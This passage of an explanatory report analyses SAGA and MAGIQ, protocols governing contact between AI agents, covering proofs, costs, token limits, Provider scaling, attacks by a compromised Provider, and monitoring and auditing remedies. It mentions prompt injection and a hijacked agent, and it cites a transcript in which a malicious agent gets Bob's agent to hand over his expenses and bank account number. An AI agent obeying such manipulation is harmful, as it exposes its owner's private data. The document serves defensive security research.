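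Unlike SAGA's proof, MAGIQ's also covers the policies. Avizeh and colleagues define an ideal system that always respects the contact lists and budgets, then show that an attacker cannot distinguish the real protocol from it. They use the Universal Composability framework, which is designed to keep such guarantees valid when many protocols run at once.

The proof assumes that the attacker chooses which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts. This simplification is common in such proofs, but it fits Mallory's agent better than Alice's, which might be hijacked by a malicious web page halfway through a conversation. The proof also doesn't address whether a message is harmful, and a prompt injection that stays within the budget complies with the policy.

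A large enough quantum computer could work out SAGA's private keys from its public ones. Avizeh and colleagues cite a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, that recommends phasing out this kind of cryptography from 2030 and disallowing it after 2035. MAGIQ uses signatures based on hash functions and a version of TLS designed to resist quantum computers.

Most of MAGIQ's extra cost comes at registration and when two agents start a session:

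| Cost | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| User's computing time to register an account | 2.34 ms | 36.2 s |
| User's computing time to register an agent | 15.09 ms | 36.0 s |
| Provider's computing time per contact request | 1.46 ms | 2.96 ms |
| Data sent to start a session | 2.12 KB | 88.65 KB |
| Data sent per request | 0.59 KB | 0.56 KB |
| Time added to a calendar or email task | 0.165 s | 0.176 s |

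The 36-second waits happen once for each account and each agent, while the user's device prepares its signing keys. Starting a session takes about 42 times as much data as in SAGA, mainly because quantum-resistant certificates and signatures are large. The added time per task is nearly the same.

Several of the SAGA figures match the April 2025 paper to the hundredth of a millisecond, which suggests that Avizeh and colleagues reused them instead of measuring SAGA again on their own machine. Small differences in the timings may therefore not mean much, but the gap in registration times is far too large for a difference in machines to explain.

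### Assessments from outside the group

Independent assessments of SAGA are scarce. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, two of its designers, also co-wrote MAGIQ and the study by Laws and colleagues, although MAGIQ's lead author is at the University of Calgary.

*NostrAgent* (2026), which appears to be independent of SAGA, proposes an identity system for agents without a central authority. It calls SAGA "the strongest centralized governance model" among the systems it compares, and credits the ProVerif results on secrecy and authentication. This verdict is a brief part of a survey of rival designs and rests on no new tests. *NostrAgent* also criticizes SAGA for making everyone depend on a single Provider. That criticism supports its own design, but Laws and colleagues make it too, and they carried out attacks to show what a compromised Provider could do.

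## Running the Provider, and what happens if it is compromised

Tight token limits make agents contact the Provider more often, which slows them down and adds load to a service that every user shares.

### The delay from tight limits

In their April 2025 paper, Syros and colleagues estimate the delay that SAGA adds to m requests:

delay = (round trip to the Provider + 7 ms) × (m ÷ Qmax, rounded up)

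The round trip is the time it takes for a message to reach the Provider and the reply to come back. The 7 milliseconds cover the cryptography, such as checking signatures and encrypting the token. Both delays occur once per token, and the last part of the formula is the number of tokens the agents need.

Suppose Alice's agent makes 100 requests and a round trip takes 150 ms:

| Qmax | Tokens needed | Total delay | Delay per request |
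|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15.7 s | 157 ms |
| 10 | 10 | 1.57 s | 15.7 ms |
| 30 | 4 | 0.63 s | 6.3 ms |
| 100 | 1 | 0.157 s | 1.6 ms |

Raising the limit from one request per token to ten saves about 14 seconds. Raising it from ten to 100 saves only another 1.4 seconds and lets a hijacked agent make ten times as many requests with each token. Almost all of the delay comes from distance, so a nearer Provider would reduce it much more than a faster processor would.

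The formula is somewhat optimistic because it counts only one trip to the Provider. Alice's agent must also send the one-time key to Bob's agent and wait for the token, and opening a new TLS connection to the Provider takes extra trips.

Syros and colleagues also had pairs of agents carry out three tasks. Calendar agents arranged a meeting, email agents collected receipts and filed an expense report, and writing agents with different expertise produced a blog post together. All of them finished. Laws and colleagues repeated the tasks in 2026 with newer models:

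| Task | Time without SAGA, 2025 | SAGA's delay | Share of total | Time without SAGA, 2026 | SAGA's delay | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 50.8 s | 0.165 s | 0.3% | 8.9 s | 0.323 s | 3.5% |
| Email | 28.2 s | 0.165 s | 0.6% | 19.3 s | 0.323 s | 1.6% |
| Writing | 364.9 s | 0.165 s | 0.05% | 35.2 s | 0.323 s | 0.9% |

The 2025 paper gives SAGA's share as under 0.6% for "the fastest calendar task", but that figure belongs to the email task, which was the fastest of the three. The delay is identical in every row, which suggests that the researchers calculated it from network records instead of timing it during each task. It also implies that each pair of agents needed only one token, so the tests provide little evidence about longer jobs.

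SAGA's share of the calendar task's running time grew more than tenfold between the two sets of tests, mostly because the newer model finished the work much faster. The delay also nearly doubled, probably in part because the 2026 setup put the Provider's database on the opposite coast of the United States from the software that queries it. SAGA's share could rise further, since models may well keep getting faster while the distance between continents stays fixed. Even so, the delay was a third of a second in a nine-second task, which few people would notice.

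### How many agents a Provider can serve

If the Provider ran on a single machine and that machine failed, agents could keep using valid tokens but couldn't get new ones. The later version of SAGA addresses this with Raft, a standard method for keeping identical copies of a database on several machines. One machine acts as leader and sends each change to the others, and the change becomes final once a majority has stored it. A group of 2f + 1 machines can survive f failures, so three machines can survive one and five can survive two.

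Copying protects the data but does not add much capacity, because every machine in the group has to store everything. SAGA adds capacity by dividing the registries among several groups of machines, called shards. This works well because most requests concern one named user or agent, and the name is enough to find the right shard.

In their 2026 conference slides, Syros and colleagues report that the Provider handled roughly 100,000 to 200,000 requests a minute for its main operations. They put its capacity at about 270 million agents with seven shards of five machines each, about five times the capacity of a single shard.

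The paper does not state the token lifetime behind its figure of 270 million agents, but it seems to be 24 hours, the longest lifetime plotted. If each agent needs one new token a day, the Provider receives 187,500 requests a minute, which fits the reported range. The same machines could serve only about 11 million agents with one-hour tokens, and about 187,500 with one-minute tokens. The 270 million figure therefore depends on tokens that could leave a blocked agent with access for up to a day.

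Even then, the calculation allows each agent only one new token a day. An agent that deals with ten others needs at least ten tokens, and a busy agent may reach Qmax long before its token expires. The realistic capacity could easily be a tenth of the headline figure, which would still be 27 million agents.

It is also unclear what code produced these results. The slides present measurements of both Raft and sharding, including a "total measured system capacity" on Amazon's cloud. But Laws and colleagues write that SAGA's code "does not implement fault-tolerance and scalability", so they added both by connecting the public code to RethinkDB, an existing database. The original team may have measured a version that it never released. An organisation that deploys the public code should not expect it to survive a machine failure or serve millions of agents.

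### Attacks by a compromised Provider

Raft can cope with machines that stop working, but not with Byzantine ones, which may behave in any way, including giving false answers. SAGA assumes that the Provider never behaves this way. Laws and colleagues drop that assumption because a dishonest employee or a flaw in shared cloud hardware could put part of the Provider under an attacker's control.

They divide the possible damage into six categories and ran 16 attacks on their own copy of the system:

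| Harm | Attacks | Effect | After the operator repairs the Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting out a user | 2 | A legitimate user could not log in | The user may stay locked out, since the damaged record takes up their only account |
| Hiding who is responsible | 1 | A user joined without an identity check | The operator may have to recheck every user |
| Leaking private data | 2 | The attacker obtained email addresses and a password | The data stays exposed |
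| Preventing control of an agent | 2 | An owner received confirmation of a change that never took effect | The owner can make the change again, but cannot undo any contact in the meantime |
| Allowing forbidden contact | 4 | An agent got past a contact policy or obtained too many one-time keys | The policy works again, but any harm to the other agent may remain |
| Blocking permitted contact | 5 | Agents could not reach others that would have admitted them | Contact resumes, but failed tasks may be hard to recover |

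A false confirmation is especially dangerous in an emergency. Bob might block Mallory's agent, see a message that the block had worked, and stop worrying while her agent continued to get keys. His own agent would not notice, because it leaves the contact policy to the Provider.

The harms can also combine. If the Provider skips Mallory's identity check and then ignores Bob's policy, her agent can reach his, and no one can trace the agent to her. In one transcript that Laws and colleagues published, a malicious agent asked for Bob's conference expenses and, supposedly to reimburse him, his bank account number, and Bob's agent sent both.

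The researchers started with control of parts of the Provider, so the attacks show what could happen after a break-in but not how hard it would be to break in. None of the attacks involved reading the agents' conversations or posing as an existing agent. SAGA's design makes both hard even for a corrupt Provider, because agents talk to each other directly and owners sign their agents' details.

Laws and colleagues propose four remedies. SAGA-BFT (for Byzantine fault tolerance) requires several machines to agree on every answer. SAGA-MON monitors the Provider's records, SAGA-AUD sends the Provider test requests, and SAGA-HYB gives different agents different levels of protection.

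| Design | Throughput compared with SAGA | Delay added to a task |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 100% | 0.323 s |
| SAGA-BFT | about 1% | 2.452 s |
| SAGA-MON | about 95% | 0.33–0.34 s |
| SAGA-AUD | about 85% | 0.33–0.34 s |
| SAGA-HYB, one of ten shards using BFT | depends on the mix | 0.632 s on average |

Throughput here means the number of contact requests the Provider can handle in a given time.

### Making the machines agree

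SAGA-BFT needs 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f compromised ones, so it needs four to tolerate one. A compromised machine might never answer, so the system acts on three answers instead of waiting for all four. If one of the three is false, the other two still form a majority. With only three machines, the system would have to act on two answers, and if they disagreed it could not tell which was true.

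This protection slows the Provider because the machines have to check with each other. In a round where every machine sends a message to every other, four machines send 12 messages and ten machines send 90. If throughput fell to 1% of normal, a Provider that normally handles 100,000 contact requests a minute would handle about 1,000.

The full design would probably be slower still, because the throughput tests replicated only the database, and SAGA-BFT is also supposed to replicate the controller, the part of the Provider that runs the protocols and applies contact policies. Laws and colleagues argue that the database accounts for most of the slowdown. The controller is also custom software, so making it Byzantine-resilient would take much more work than swapping in a ready-made database, and mistakes in such protocols have caused security holes before.

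With four machines, SAGA-BFT can prevent every kind of attack in the table except data leaks, as long as the attacker controls at most one of the machines running each part of the Provider. That assumption is reasonable if different organisations run the machines, but much less safe if one company runs identical software on all of them, because a single flaw or dishonest administrator could compromise the whole group.

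### Monitoring the Provider's records

SAGA-MON is designed to detect Provider misbehavior quickly rather than prevent it. A separate program, the verifier, records each request before it reaches the Provider's software, then looks for the matching change in the database. If Bob blocks Mallory's agent and no such change appears, the verifier raises an alarm. It also raises one if the database changes without a request, or if the Provider's decision on a contact request conflicts with the policy, the remaining budget or the supply of keys.

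A legitimate change may arrive late, so the verifier waits for a set period before it treats a missing change as suspicious. A longer wait causes fewer false alarms but gives the attacker more time. Laws and colleagues chose 100 milliseconds, which they calculated would eliminate nearly all false alarms with the controller and database on opposite coasts of the United States. A database in Europe or Asia would need a longer wait.

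In a 60-second test, the verifier detected every attack after a brief delay. The operator could then restore the compromised part from a trusted copy while users paused their agents. But the test covered only a malicious controller and did not include skipped identity checks. It also relied on ordinary database queries, which a compromised database could answer falsely. The paper recommends reading the database files directly from disk in a real system.

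Monitoring moves much of the trust from the Provider's software to the company that runs the cloud. The verifier must be secure, its record of requests must be complete, and a majority of the machines in each group must keep accurate logs. A corrupt operator could switch the monitoring off or ignore its alarms.

### Auditing with test requests

With SAGA-AUD, users can check the Provider without the operator's help. They send requests whose correct answers they already know:

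- They try to sign up with invalid credentials, which the Provider should refuse.
- They register an agent, revoke it, and check that nobody can still look it up.
- They register two agents whose policies forbid contact, and check that the Provider keeps them apart.
- They register two agents whose policies allow contact, and check that the Provider connects them.

The expected time before a check catches the Provider is:

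d ÷ (1 − (1 − aq)ᵐ)

Here d is the length of an audit cycle, m is the number of checks in each cycle, a is the probability that the Provider attacks any given request, and q is the probability that a check detects such an attack. One check therefore catches the Provider with probability aq, and all m checks miss with probability (1 − aq)ᵐ. The probability of catching the Provider in one cycle is therefore 1 − (1 − aq)ᵐ.

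Suppose auditors make four checks every 15 seconds and detect any attack on a check. If the Provider attacks 30% of requests, there is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that it attacks none of the four checks. The auditors therefore have a 76% chance of detecting it in each cycle, and detection takes about 20 seconds on average. If the Provider attacks only 1% of requests, the chance per cycle drops to 3.9% and the average time rises to 381 seconds, over six minutes. A Provider handling 100,000 requests a minute would attack more than 6,000 of them in that time.

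Faster audits help, but auditors would have to repeat all four checks about every half second to have a 99% chance of detecting a 1% attack rate within a minute.

Laws and colleagues tested auditing with a 30% attack rate. They left out attacks on identity checks, so only three of the four checks could detect anything, which raises the expected detection time to about 23 seconds. The number of detections in one minute was close to the 3.6 they had calculated. This supports the arithmetic, but it doesn't test the formula's assumption that the Provider attacks all users at random, because the simulation made the same assumption.

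A real attacker may care about only one person. A Provider could let Mallory's agent reach Bob's and treat everybody else correctly. Tests run by other users would never detect this, because a in the formula would be zero for them. Even Bob might miss it if he tested only newly registered agents and not his calendar agent. The researchers emphasise that auditors must look like ordinary users, but this attacker would only need to recognise Bob.

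The checks may also be hard to disguise as ordinary use, because few users repeatedly register agents and revoke them moments later. Laws and colleagues suggest random timing, ordinary software and a large group of participants, but making the checks more realistic may also make them less frequent.

### Different protection for different agents

SAGA-HYB divides users and agents among several shards, each with its own controller and database. A bank could put its agents on a BFT shard, while a hobbyist could use a lower-overhead shard with monitoring or with only Raft. If an attacker compromised one of ten equal shards, about a tenth of the registry would be at risk.

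The average delay in the table understates how long some users would wait. Laws and colleagues average the delays of one BFT shard and nine monitored shards, then add the delay from the router that directs each request. An agent contacting the bank would wait about two and a half seconds, and adding more monitored shards would lower the average without shortening that wait.

The shards are also not completely separate. The router chooses a shard based on the agent the caller wants to reach, so the bank's contact policy would stay on the protected shard. But a compromised shard elsewhere could register someone without an identity check, and that person's agent could then contact the bank's agents if a broad wildcard in the bank's policy admitted it. The operator would also have to protect the router, because everyone depends on it.

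### Why none of the remedies stops data leaks

A compromised Provider can copy Alice's email address and password while answering every request correctly. The machines in SAGA-BFT would still agree on each answer, the verifier in SAGA-MON would find the expected changes in the database, and the auditors would see nothing wrong. SAGA-HYB combines these methods, so it has the same weakness.

Some of the remedies may create more places where data could leak. SAGA-BFT needs more copies of the registry, and an attacker has to read only one. In SAGA-MON, the verifier sees decrypted requests, which could include passwords. Storing only a hash of each password does not help when Alice logs in, because she sends the password itself to the Provider. An attacker who captures it there could log in as her or try it on her other accounts.
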